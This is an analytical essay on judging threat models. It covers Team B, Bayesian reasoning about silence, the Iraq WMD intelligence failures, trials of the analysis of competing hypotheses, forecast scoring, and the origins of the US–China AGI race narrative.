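One of the group's papers covered Soviet efforts to find American missile submarines, the hardest part of the US nuclear force to destroy. The Soviets lagged in detecting submarines by sound and had spent heavily since the mid-1960s on other methods, such as sensing magnetic disturbances or the traces a submarine leaves in the water. The agencies had concluded in 1975 that these methods were unlikely to succeed within ten years. Team B did not claim that anyone had seen a working system in service. Given the money spent, it found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have "deployed some operational non-acoustic systems". A simpler explanation was that the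 research had not yet produced anything that worked.

Team B had a better case when it objected to the agencies' confidence. A breakthrough is hard to rule out over ten years, and the Navy kept much of the relevant evidence to itself. Team B asked for a review by neutral scientists, which would have been sensible whatever the Soviets had. But its inference from the absence of a known system would have been weak even if the Soviets were hiding one.

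Opinions of the Team B exercise still differ. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the group represented only one segment of opinion and spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, although it had agreed to write alternatives to the new one. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the group with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, and argues that American analysts still make some of the mistakes Team B identified.

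### How much silence should count

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that someone has stolen one of its designs, and then hears nothing more. The more likely it is that a theft would have come to light by now, the more this silence should reassure the company.

Suppose thieves have robbed 300 of 1,000 companies, and each victim has a 0.2 chance of discovering the theft. About 60 victims will find out and 240 won't. The 700 companies that weren't robbed will also have heard nothing, so the probability that a company that has heard nothing is a victim is 240 in 940, or about 0.26. If the chance of discovery is 0.8, only 60 victims won't know, and the probability falls to 60 in 760, or about 0.08.

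This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. For the first case, it gives 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7). The calculation assumes that no company wrongly believes it has lost a design.

If the starting probability that thefts have occurred is 0.3, hearing of none cannot raise it, however likely a theft is to be discovered. If thefts never come to light, silence leaves the probability unchanged. Team B could reasonably have argued that heavy Soviet spending made a working system more likely. Failing to see one should then have lowered that probability, by an amount that depended on how visible such a system would be.

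A sudden silence is different. If a rival's scientists stop publishing in a field where they used to publish freely, that is some evidence of a secret programme, because such a programme would make them more likely to stop.

Years of silence can also add up as evidence. If each year brings an independent 0.2 chance of discovery, five quiet years reduce the company's 0.3 to about 0.12. The estimate falls this far only if each year offers a new opportunity to notice, so five years in which nobody looked are no more reassuring than one.

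When a search finds nothing, most disputes about what that shows are disputes about how likely the search was to find the target if it existed. That estimate is easy to revise afterwards, because someone who expected the search to succeed can decide that the target was unusually well hidden. The remedy is to write down the estimate before searching.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no such stockpiles and concluded that nuclear work had essentially ended in 1991. In 2005 the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had appointed to find out what went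 wrong, reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

Part of the explanation is that the agencies had earlier underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* recounts that in November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer. They had also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but in 1995 it admitted to about 30,000.

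Analysts were right to conclude that Iraq could hide a weapons programme from them. As in the stolen design example, they had reason to lower their estimate of the chance that they would detect an existing programme, from something like 0.8 to something like 0.2. Finding nothing would then be only weak evidence that no programme existed. They applied this lesson carefully for some years, and as late as December 2000 they reported that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to restart its nuclear work.

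US intelligence agencies began to change their view of Iraq's nuclear programme in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form used in bombs. The Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

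All the agencies agreed that Iraq's aluminium tubes could be used in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this agreement to policymakers. But the tubes could also be used in rockets, so the useful question was which purpose made this purchase more likely. The tubes were so poorly suited to enrichment that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* describes another argument from the department's experts. A real centrifuge programme would have needed hundreds of thousands of other specific parts, and there was no sign that Iraq had sought them. Purchases on that scale are hard to hide, so the lack of any sign was strong evidence against such a programme. Iraq had tried to buy magnets and balancing machines, which a centrifuge plant would need, but these also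 have other uses, and nothing tied them to a nuclear programme.

When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story". Iraq would have said so whether or not it was true, so the statement was hardly evidence either way, yet CIA analysts took it as support for their view that the tubes were for centrifuges. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

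Other checks failed too. The Army's conventional weapons experts advised that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which strengthened the CIA's confidence. But the Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. In the estimate, the agencies cited a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of how important the purchase was, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a tube made to looser tolerances.

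Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* points out that the agencies also compared the tubes with two different centrifuge designs. The diameter was close to that of one design, and the length and thickness resembled those of another, which no country had ever used on a significant scale. The article compares this to finding a creature with the weight of a child and the height of an adult, and concluding that it must be human.

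The CIA's one good question was why Iraq demanded such precise tubes for simple rockets. Iraq Survey Group investigators found that the rocket programme had accepted worse, Iraqi-made tubes even while seeking better ones abroad. They attributed this mostly to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers who tightened specifications because they feared their superiors, which an analyst in 2002 could not easily have known.

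### Curveball's mobile laboratories

The agencies' confidence in Iraq's biological weapons came mostly from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories. The Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to find out whether he was reliable. It regarded itself as a "conduit" and left the checking to analysts. The foreign service would not let American officers question him directly.

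Satellite images contradicted some of his information by showing a wall across the route that he said the vehicles used. Analysts speculated that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. The CIA told a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors indicated that the mobile units were well hidden. As with the missing Soviet system, the failure to find the units had become evidence that they existed.

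The agencies attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources in the estimate. Two of the other sources had supplied one report each. A third came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Pentagon had officially labelled him a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts began using it again in July.

Curveball's false reports even raised the agencies' confidence that Iraq had weapons he had not described. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little left of its chemical programme. The reports reversed that shift, because the analysts reasoned that a government hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

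By late 2002 some CIA officers were warning that Curveball might be lying. A division chief said a representative of the foreign service had told him so over lunch. Senior officials do not remember receiving these warnings, and the warnings never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The CIA formally withdrew the Curveball reports in May 2004.

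The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. It thought their starting assumption was reasonable, because Iraq had used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors, but it blamed them for treating that assumption as settled and demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons. They never seriously considered that Saddam Hussein might have destroyed his stocks while leaving the world unsure whether he had. He wanted sanctions to end, but he also wanted to look strong at home and abroad. This explanation fitted both his obstruction and the empty sites, though the commission doubted that considering it would have changed the agencies' conclusions.

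Iraq is one case, but a much larger sample shows a similar tendency. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 probability judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries, all NATO allies or partners. Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true 58% of the time, and the officials were especially prone to believing false statements. These were quick survey answers, and formal intelligence work can be more careful. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident.

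### Retracted claims from the Iraq war

Analysts used the fabricator's report despite the Pentagon's label. Lewandowsky, Stritzke and colleagues found in *Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation* (2005) that ordinary readers can make a similar mistake even when they remember the correction.

Between mid-April and early May 2003, as the main fighting in Iraq was ending, researchers gave questionnaires to 872 people at universities: 302 in the United States and 158 in Australia, which had both joined the invasion, and 412 in Germany, which had opposed it. Each questionnaire described four true events, four that the media had reported as fact and later corrected, and four that the researchers had invented. One of the corrected stories was that Iraqis had executed captured allied soldiers. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had announced this, and his own defence officials had substantially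 qualified it the next day.

Participants rated how well they remembered each event and how likely it was to be true, on scales from 0 to 4. Later in the questionnaire they rated how sure they were that someone had retracted it. Among those who remembered a false report and also knew about its retraction, the 50 Germans tended to disbelieve the reports, while the 62 Americans tended to believe them anyway. The 29 Australians gave ratings close to the Germans', but were too few to be sure that they leaned either way.

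The researchers also asked whether anyone had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nobody had, though the news had carried many tentative reports of finds. About 34% of the Americans believed that someone had, compared with 17% of the Australians and 5% of the Germans.

Lewandowsky and colleagues attribute the difference to suspicion. People who doubted that the war was about destroying Iraq's weapons paid more attention to retractions, whichever country they were in. The study cannot show that suspicion was the cause, because the researchers compared people who already differed in their politics and the news they saw, and its university samples do not represent whole countries. Americans in April 2003 may also have had more reason to want the reports to be true.

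In laboratory experiments, a retraction typically at most halves how often people rely on a false claim. In one of them, people read about a jewellery theft and kept treating the first suspect as guilty, even though they remembered that he had an alibi. They stopped when the story gave them another culprit. A correction should therefore work better if it offers another explanation than if it only denies the claim. It may still fail, as it did when the Energy Department argued that the aluminium tubes were for rockets and most agencies rejected that explanation.

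### Who gets the blame for a mistake

Officials can expect an inquiry if they dismiss a danger that turns out to be real, but they often face no consequences for exaggerating one, because the harm falls on others, such as the scientists whom the FBI wrongly suspected or the companies that lost satellite sales. Officials who know this have a reason to keep an alarming threat model even when they privately doubt it.

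The Energy Department's behaviour in 2002 is a rare documented example. It rejected the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, the tubes, but still endorsed that conclusion on much weaker grounds. The department's analyst at the drafting meetings denied that anyone applied pressure, but admitted to the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding the programme. A former senior intelligence officer thought the department's position "made sense politically but not substantively".

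Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe "accountability ping-pong". Critics faulted the agencies for failing to connect the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, then for drawing too many connections in the evidence on Iraq. Each round of criticism pushes analysts to warn of threats more readily or less readily, without making them better at distinguishing real threats from false ones.

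Suppose two analysts each judge 100 real threats and 100 harmless situations. The first catches 60 of the threats and raises 10 false alarms, while the second catches 90 and raises 40. On the standard model of such judgements, they are equally skilled, but the second gives warning on weaker evidence. If critics punish the first analyst for her 40 misses, she will probably start giving warning on weaker evidence too, without becoming more skilled.

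Unequal penalties can push the threshold for issuing a warning very low. If a missed attack would hurt an official's career nine times as much as a false alarm, she benefits from warning of any threat with a probability above 10%. Nine out of ten warnings at that threshold will be false. This may be a sensible warning policy, but it will mislead a minister who takes each warning to mean that an attack is probable.

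The evidence that misses are punished more heavily than false alarms is therefore mixed. Intelligence agencies suffered badly for their false alarm over Iraq, but in that case a war followed, and investigators then searched the country and found no weapons stockpiles. Most false alarms are never tested so publicly.

### The case for planning for the worst

Planners often defend exaggeration on the grounds that a government that fails to prepare for an attack may lose a city, while preparing for one that never comes wastes money. Adversaries hide their plans, so proof may come too late. Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, famously made this argument in a television interview on 8 September 2002, quoted by the Institute for Science and International Security (2003): "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud."

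Some historical cases support the argument. The agencies missed most of Iraq's weapons work before 1991, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb years before they thought it likely.

A security measure can be worth buying even when the threat is unlikely. Suppose a company puts the chance of a theft in the coming year at 2% and the loss at $500 million. A security system that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk would prevent an average of $5 million in losses a year. It would be worth buying even if the chance of theft were only 0.5%, so the company gains nothing by persuading itself that a theft is likely.

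The same calculation shows where the argument fails. If the system can block the methods used in only one theft in ten, the average saving drops to $500,000 and the system costs more than it saves. If the system drives away good staff, bringing its cost to $30 million a year, the chance of theft would have to exceed 12% to justify it. A large possible loss cannot by itself justify a precaution that targets the wrong method or does serious damage of its own.

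Team B complained that the agencies treated the chance of a Soviet breakthrough as zero. That was a fair criticism, but almost any disaster is possible, so a government deciding which ones to prepare for needs to know roughly how likely each one is.

The network that detected the first Soviet atomic test meets these conditions well, because it did no harm even though the forecast was wrong. The invasion of Iraq does not meet them. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* warned that even a successful war could leave weapons material missing and weapons scientists at large, and could lead other states to conclude that only nuclear weapons prevent an invasion. A worst-case planner should have counted those dangers too.

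Rice's argument also relied on more certainty than worst-case planning requires. She admitted that nobody knew how soon Iraq could acquire a nuclear weapon, but said "we do know" it was pursuing one. Her first reason was the tubes, which she called "really only suited" to nuclear programmes. The public version of the October estimate obscured the dispute further. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it mentioned only that some "specialists" disagreed about the tubes, when whole agencies did.

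Tetlock and Mellers recommend separating judgements of probability from judgements about which mistake would be worse. Otherwise people may apply the same caution twice. An analyst who thinks a threat is 10% likely may report 40% to be safe, and a minister who also wants to be safe may then treat 40% as near certainty.

Carnegie concluded that intelligence on Iraq was not accurate enough to justify acting without an imminent threat. That standard is much more persuasive for a war than for a minor precaution such as better locks, which a 2% risk can justify. In late 2002 the United States also had a less drastic option, because UN inspectors had returned to Iraq. Before the invasion they reported no evidence of stockpiles or revived programmes, as the Arms Control Association notes, although they could not account for some old chemical and biological stocks. Iraq had stopped inspections in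 1998 and might have done so again. But each month of searching would have raised the chance of finding any weapons that existed, so finding none would have become stronger evidence that there were none.

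## Ways to check a threat model, and how well they work

In 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, Congress required American intelligence agencies to use "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures meant to stop analysts from settling on an answer too early. Hardly anyone had tested them. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the agencies adopted such techniques on the authority of respected insiders, and that some may lower the quality of analysis.

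### Heuer's matrix

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, set out the best-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, thought that most analysts pick the answer that seems likeliest and then check whether the evidence fits it, without noticing that the same evidence fits other answers too. ACH makes them compare all the plausible answers at once. The book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, gives eight steps:

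1. List the possible explanations, preferably in a group of people with different backgrounds. Keep an explanation that merely lacks evidence until something counts against it.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything that should be visible but is not.
3. Draw a matrix with explanations across the top and evidence down the side. Take one row at a time and mark whether that item fits each explanation.
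4. Remove items that fit every explanation equally well, and reword the explanations if necessary.
5. Work down each column and try to reject explanations. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few most important items were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the ones that came second and third.
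8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

A simplified matrix for the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes might have looked like this in 2002:

| Evidence | Tubes for centrifuges | Tubes for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq said the tubes were for rockets | Fits | Fits |
| They had the same dimensions and alloy as rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Does not fit | Fits |
| Nobody saw Iraq seeking the many other parts a centrifuge plant needs | Does not fit | Fits |
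| Iraq demanded more precise tubes than simple rockets seem to need | Fits | Does not fit |

Iraq's statement fits both columns, so the analyst removes it at step 4. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. The centrifuge column then has two items against it, and the rocket column has one, the demand for precise tubes. At step 6, the analyst returns to that item to find out what precision the original Italian rocket required. A CIA officer suggested this check in September 2002, and the agency refused.

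Someone who believed the centrifuge explanation could have filled in the matrix differently. If Iraq had chosen the dimensions of its old rockets as a disguise, the second row would fit both explanations. The method exposes that assumption so that a colleague can challenge it, but it can't settle who is right.

### Trials of the method

In a 2000 comparison, Air Force sergeant Robert Folker found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). Later trials have been much less encouraging.

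Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran a randomised trial with 50 British analysts who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them took a half-day course in the method and then had to use it. The others worked however they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke, and how common each one was in each tribe. The right answer under Bayes' rule was a tribe called the Conda, with a probability of 46%.

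Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. A random guess would be right one time in four.

The training did change how the analysts worked. Twenty trained analysts considered how well each fact distinguished between the tribes, compared with eight untrained ones. Fifteen trained analysts checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one untrained analyst. But only three trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, while 13 untrained analysts did. Heuer's steps give no guidance on these starting probabilities. Nine trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix.

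The researchers also asked the analysts for the probability of each of the four tribes. These should add up to 100%, but the trained analysts' figures added up to 177% on average and the untrained analysts' to 154%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100% and then averaging them across all 50 analysts cut the error by 61%. Random numbers adjusted and averaged the same way also moved closer to the right values, but only the analysts' combined figures moved closer to the right order of tribes.

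The trial was a hard test for ACH because the right answer depended on the population shares, which the method neglects. It did not test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise miss, because the analysts received a complete list of possible answers. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is reasonable for the scoring steps, but analysts are most likely to overlook an explanation when the problem is messy.

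Other experiments tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In a study of 24 people, it did so only for those with no experience of analysis. The version that the British government teaches its analysts made no significant difference in a controlled trial. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 161 university staff and students the same evidence in different layouts. Heuer's matrix did not reduce the bias, but a matrix with the rows and columns swapped did. Most of the 62 Dutch military analysts they also tested showed no confirmation bias to begin with.

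That result is compatible with the history of the Iraq estimate, because the Dutch analysts had no earlier judgement to defend, no superior who had already briefed a minister, and no colleagues who had spent a year on the opposite theory.

The counting rule itself can also mislead. Suppose one explanation has four strong points for it and one strong point against it, while another has nothing for it and one weak point against it. Counting only the evidence against each makes the second look more likely. Heuer called the count a rough ranking and wrote that the analyst, not the matrix, must decide. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's own journal, argues more broadly that Heuer taught analysts to watch for psychological tricks but neglected errors of logic. It is still worth asking which evidence separates one explanation from another, and the trained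 analysts did ask this more often. The evidence gives much less support to the rest of the procedure.

### Scoring forecasts

In 1961 American military planners put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts that Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, had meant "not too good". A number would have prevented the misunderstanding and let someone score the forecast against the outcome.

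The usual way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The average score was 0.074, where lower is better. Giving the overall frequency of the events as every forecast would have scored 0.24. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. They were too cautious, because events they considered likely happened more often than they said, whereas the NATO officials in Friedman's survey were far too confident. Making each probability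 more extreme, such as changing 75% to 90%, cut the average gap between forecast and frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy this correction without first studying their own forecasts.

*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) questioned how much the Canadian result proves, partly because 59% of the analysts' forecasts covered less than six months and 96% less than a year. More than half scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many questions were easy. A later study by Mandel and Barnes, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no evidence that easy topics were the main explanation, since the analysts did just as well on the key judgements highlighted in their reports. The objection about time still holds. Scores for six-month forecasts are weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast Soviet missile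 numbers up to three years ahead, as the American agencies were doing in February 1960.

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tested forecasting on a larger scale by paying five university groups to compete at predicting events such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, as *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Mellers helped to run with volunteers from around the world, won. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Over two years, 743 of its participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events, and those who forecast well tended to keep doing so. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) links accuracy to training in probability and to working in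 teams that shared information and discussed their reasons.

The Good Judgment Project did 25 to 30% better than a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes this figure, which comes from the project's own winning team. If it is right, good method helped more on these questions than access to classified information.

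Only some of what analysts write can be scored. Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgements by Canadian analysts. A quarter of them explained events instead of predicting them, and 15% were conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Others used words such as "could" or "might", which the analysts had considered too vague to express as a number, or described events so loosely that experts couldn't tell afterwards whether they had happened. That left 1,562 judgements, about 40%, with a clear result. Much of a threat model is explanation, so most of it couldn't be scored unless someone first turned it into predictions.

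### Outside reviewers and rival teams

A government can also ask other people to review its evidence. These reviews are harder to test than ACH because a government usually sets one up for a single dispute, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. In the historical cases, who the reviewers were and what they saw seem to have mattered more than whether they were outsiders.

RAND had only the Air Force's figures on Soviet missiles, the Army's rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, and the organisers of Team B picked its members for their views. The Energy Department had both the expertise and the evidence on the tubes, but the other agencies could overrule it.

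Telling reviewers to be fair does not make up for choosing them badly. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes an experiment in which people acting as expert witnesses leaned towards the side that had hired them. In later experiments, neither asking participants to consider evidence for and against a witness nor giving them three alternative scenarios made a difference. Groups with mixed beliefs may do better. Dhami and colleagues review a small study of nine three-person student groups, in which those who started with similar beliefs showed more confirmation bias than those who started with different ones.

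A review is therefore most likely to work when the reviewers see all the evidence, were not chosen for their opinions, and the officials they criticise have to answer in writing. The neutral scientific review that Team B requested would have met most of these conditions better than Team B did.

### The five checks

The trials and the historical cases support five checks that someone can apply to a threat model before a rule depends on it:

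1. State the claim as a prediction that could turn out wrong by a given date. The missile forecasts gave numbers for mid-1961, so photographs from the CORONA satellites could show that they were wrong.
2. Separate intent, capability and method, and ask what evidence there is for each. In 1958 the agencies calculated how many missiles the Soviets could have, and officials came to expect that many.
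3. Set the evidence against a rival explanation, and give weight only to what fits one better than the other.
4. Ask how likely the evidence, or its absence, would be if the claim were false. In 1998 American agencies saw no sign that India was about to test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer points out that if India had been hiding its preparations, the agencies should not have expected to see any.
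5. Work out what it would cost to be wrong in each direction, and give any rule a review date. Congress gave the 1998 satellite law none, and the formal risk assessment came 13 years after the rule took effect.

Scored forecasts provide good evidence for the first check, at least for events within a year. The third and fourth keep the useful part of ACH, but in the trials, asking these questions did not reliably lead to the right answer. The second and fifth are based on the historical cases and simple arithmetic. Nobody has tested the five checks as a set.

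### The checks applied to the grains of sand

When the Los Angeles Times carried the FBI's beach story in 1988, the theory predicted that there would be little evidence, so no one could have set a date by which it would be proved wrong. But some of its claims can be turned into testable predictions. Someone who believed the 2004 handbook's claim that 98% of recruitment efforts were aimed at Chinese Americans could predict that at least 90 of the next 100 people convicted in the United States of spying for China will be of Chinese descent.

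The prediction could still come true only because investigators looked mainly at Chinese Americans, so a failure would be more informative than a success. A fairer test would count only agents exposed by defectors or captured documents.

The theory is much less convincing when intent, capability and method are assessed separately. The evidence that China wanted foreign technology was strong in 1988 and has grown stronger since. The evidence on capability was mixed, since purges had weakened China's intelligence services but they had still run Larry Chin as a spy for decades. The beach story is almost entirely about method, for which the evidence was weakest.

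The rival to the grains-of-sand theory is Mattis's account of separate professional, open and private collectors. The FBI had seen many Chinese visitors gathering scraps of information with no obvious direction, but one would expect this under either explanation. Chin's payments, couriers and prearranged meetings, which American officials had known about since 1985, fit Mattis's account much better. Peter Lee, who answered Chinese scientists' questions out of sympathy, fits the grains-of-sand theory better. The long-standing ties between Chinese officers and people who share their language also fit that theory better, although Mattis can explain them too.

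The FBI's main observation supports the theory only to the extent that it would be less likely if the theory were false. Students and business people pick up odd pieces of information anyway, so suppose the chance of seeing many Chinese visitors do this is 90% if the theory is true and 80% if it is false. Someone who thought the theory was 50% likely should then raise that to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but no plausible choice makes the observation decisive. The lack of prosecutions is no better as evidence, because there would be few cases whether the spies were amateurs who leave no trace or professionals who meet their agents inside China, where the FBI cannot follow.

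The errors also have different consequences. If the FBI ignored a true theory, companies and laboratories would steadily lose know-how through conversations and visits. Defenders can reduce that loss without knowing anyone's ancestry, by limiting access to files and telling staff what they may discuss. If the FBI acted on a false theory, it would put innocent people under suspicion, as it did with Harry Sheng, and pay less attention to people like Shriver and Fondren. Limits on access and discussion work fairly well whether or not the theory is true, which is a good reason to prefer them to acting on the theory while the evidence is unclear.

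The FBI could also have set a date to review its card index of ethnic Chinese scientists. Two years after starting the index, it could have counted the spies the index had helped to find and the people who had come under suspicion because of it.

A careful official who applied the checks in 1988 would probably have kept the theory's claim that many people collect technology for China, but stopped treating ancestry, sentiment and amateur technique as the explanation. The example is easier than a real case because anyone working through it today knows how the argument turned out, and so knows which evidence to look for.

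### Where the checks fall short

None of the checks can supply an explanation that nobody has thought of. A matrix of hypotheses about Iraq's weapons in 2002 would have been neat but incomplete without a column for the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed them and was keeping the world in doubt about it.

Predictions also do little to test claims about rare events. If an analyst gives a 10% chance of war within a year and there is no war, she may have been right, or the danger may have been much greater. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a fatal clash between China and Japan in the East China Sea. A forecaster who said it would not happen may score well even in a year when one nervous junior officer could have started it. The Brier score also treats false alarms and misses alike, so a forecaster whose only error was failing to predict a world war could rank first. The consequences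 of error therefore need a separate check.

People will disagree about whether a threat model passes a check. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes a study in which Marcoci and colleagues asked raters to judge intelligence reports against the American intelligence agencies' own standards. Single raters were unreliable, and it took groups of at least three to produce dependable assessments. An official who checks her own threat model is likely to be even less reliable.

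Secrecy causes the most trouble for the third and fourth checks. Members of the public can see whether an official has made a prediction, whether a speech conflates intent and method, and whether a law has a review date. They usually can't see the evidence or judge how likely the agencies were to detect something if it existed. Critics of the Cox Report had this problem. Officials can always say, sometimes truthfully, that the missing evidence is classified.

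Canada found a partial way to let the public check secret forecasts. Its analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports and left them out of the finished ones. Two experts from outside the analysts' division recorded what happened, and Mandel and Barnes published the scores with only a few edited examples. Readers learned how often the analysts were right without learning what they had said about any country. A government that wants the public to accept a threat model based on secret evidence could publish the same kind of record, including the forecasts that were too vague to score.

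## Checking the claim of a US–China race to AGI

The belief that the United States and China are racing to build AGI combines three claims: that China's government is trying to build it first, that Chinese developers are close enough to succeed, and that the first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage. Commentators often treat these claims as one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) credited China with talent, political will and long-term investment, noted that it lacked the best chips, and warned that a decisive Chinese lead would make American economic and military dominance "evaporate".

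Any of the three claims can be true without the others. Chinese companies could be three months behind while their government cares more about factory robots than AGI. The government could want AGI badly and be years away from it. The first country to build AGI might gain little if others copied it within a year.

### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

The race framing began with a plan that China's State Council published in July 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces how American companies and officials interpreted the plan. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the moment to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told senators in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies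 such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

The AGI version also dates from 2017. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". No evidence of such a project has become public.

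In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. (Transformer says the 2022 rules also covered model weights, but those controls came in the rule of January 2025 that the government never enforced.)

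After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, many officials came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in its strongest form in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the United States start a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI, which Altman had claimed seven years earlier that China already had.

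President Trump kept the goal of winning the race but changed what winning meant. Several of his officials doubted that AGI was close, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy at the time, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argued that strict controls made sense only if superintelligence was near, and that AI progress had plateaued. Progress had not plateaued, but the claim about controls is sound. Officials have now used the goal of winning the race to justify both restricting chip sales to China and allowing them.

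### Who gains from the story

Some of the people who shaped the chip controls had worried about advanced AI for years. Jason Matheny, who worked on the 2021 commission and then at the White House, had earlier studied risks to human survival at Oxford. Officials also had reasons for the controls unrelated to AGI, including Chinese weapons research and cyber-espionage.

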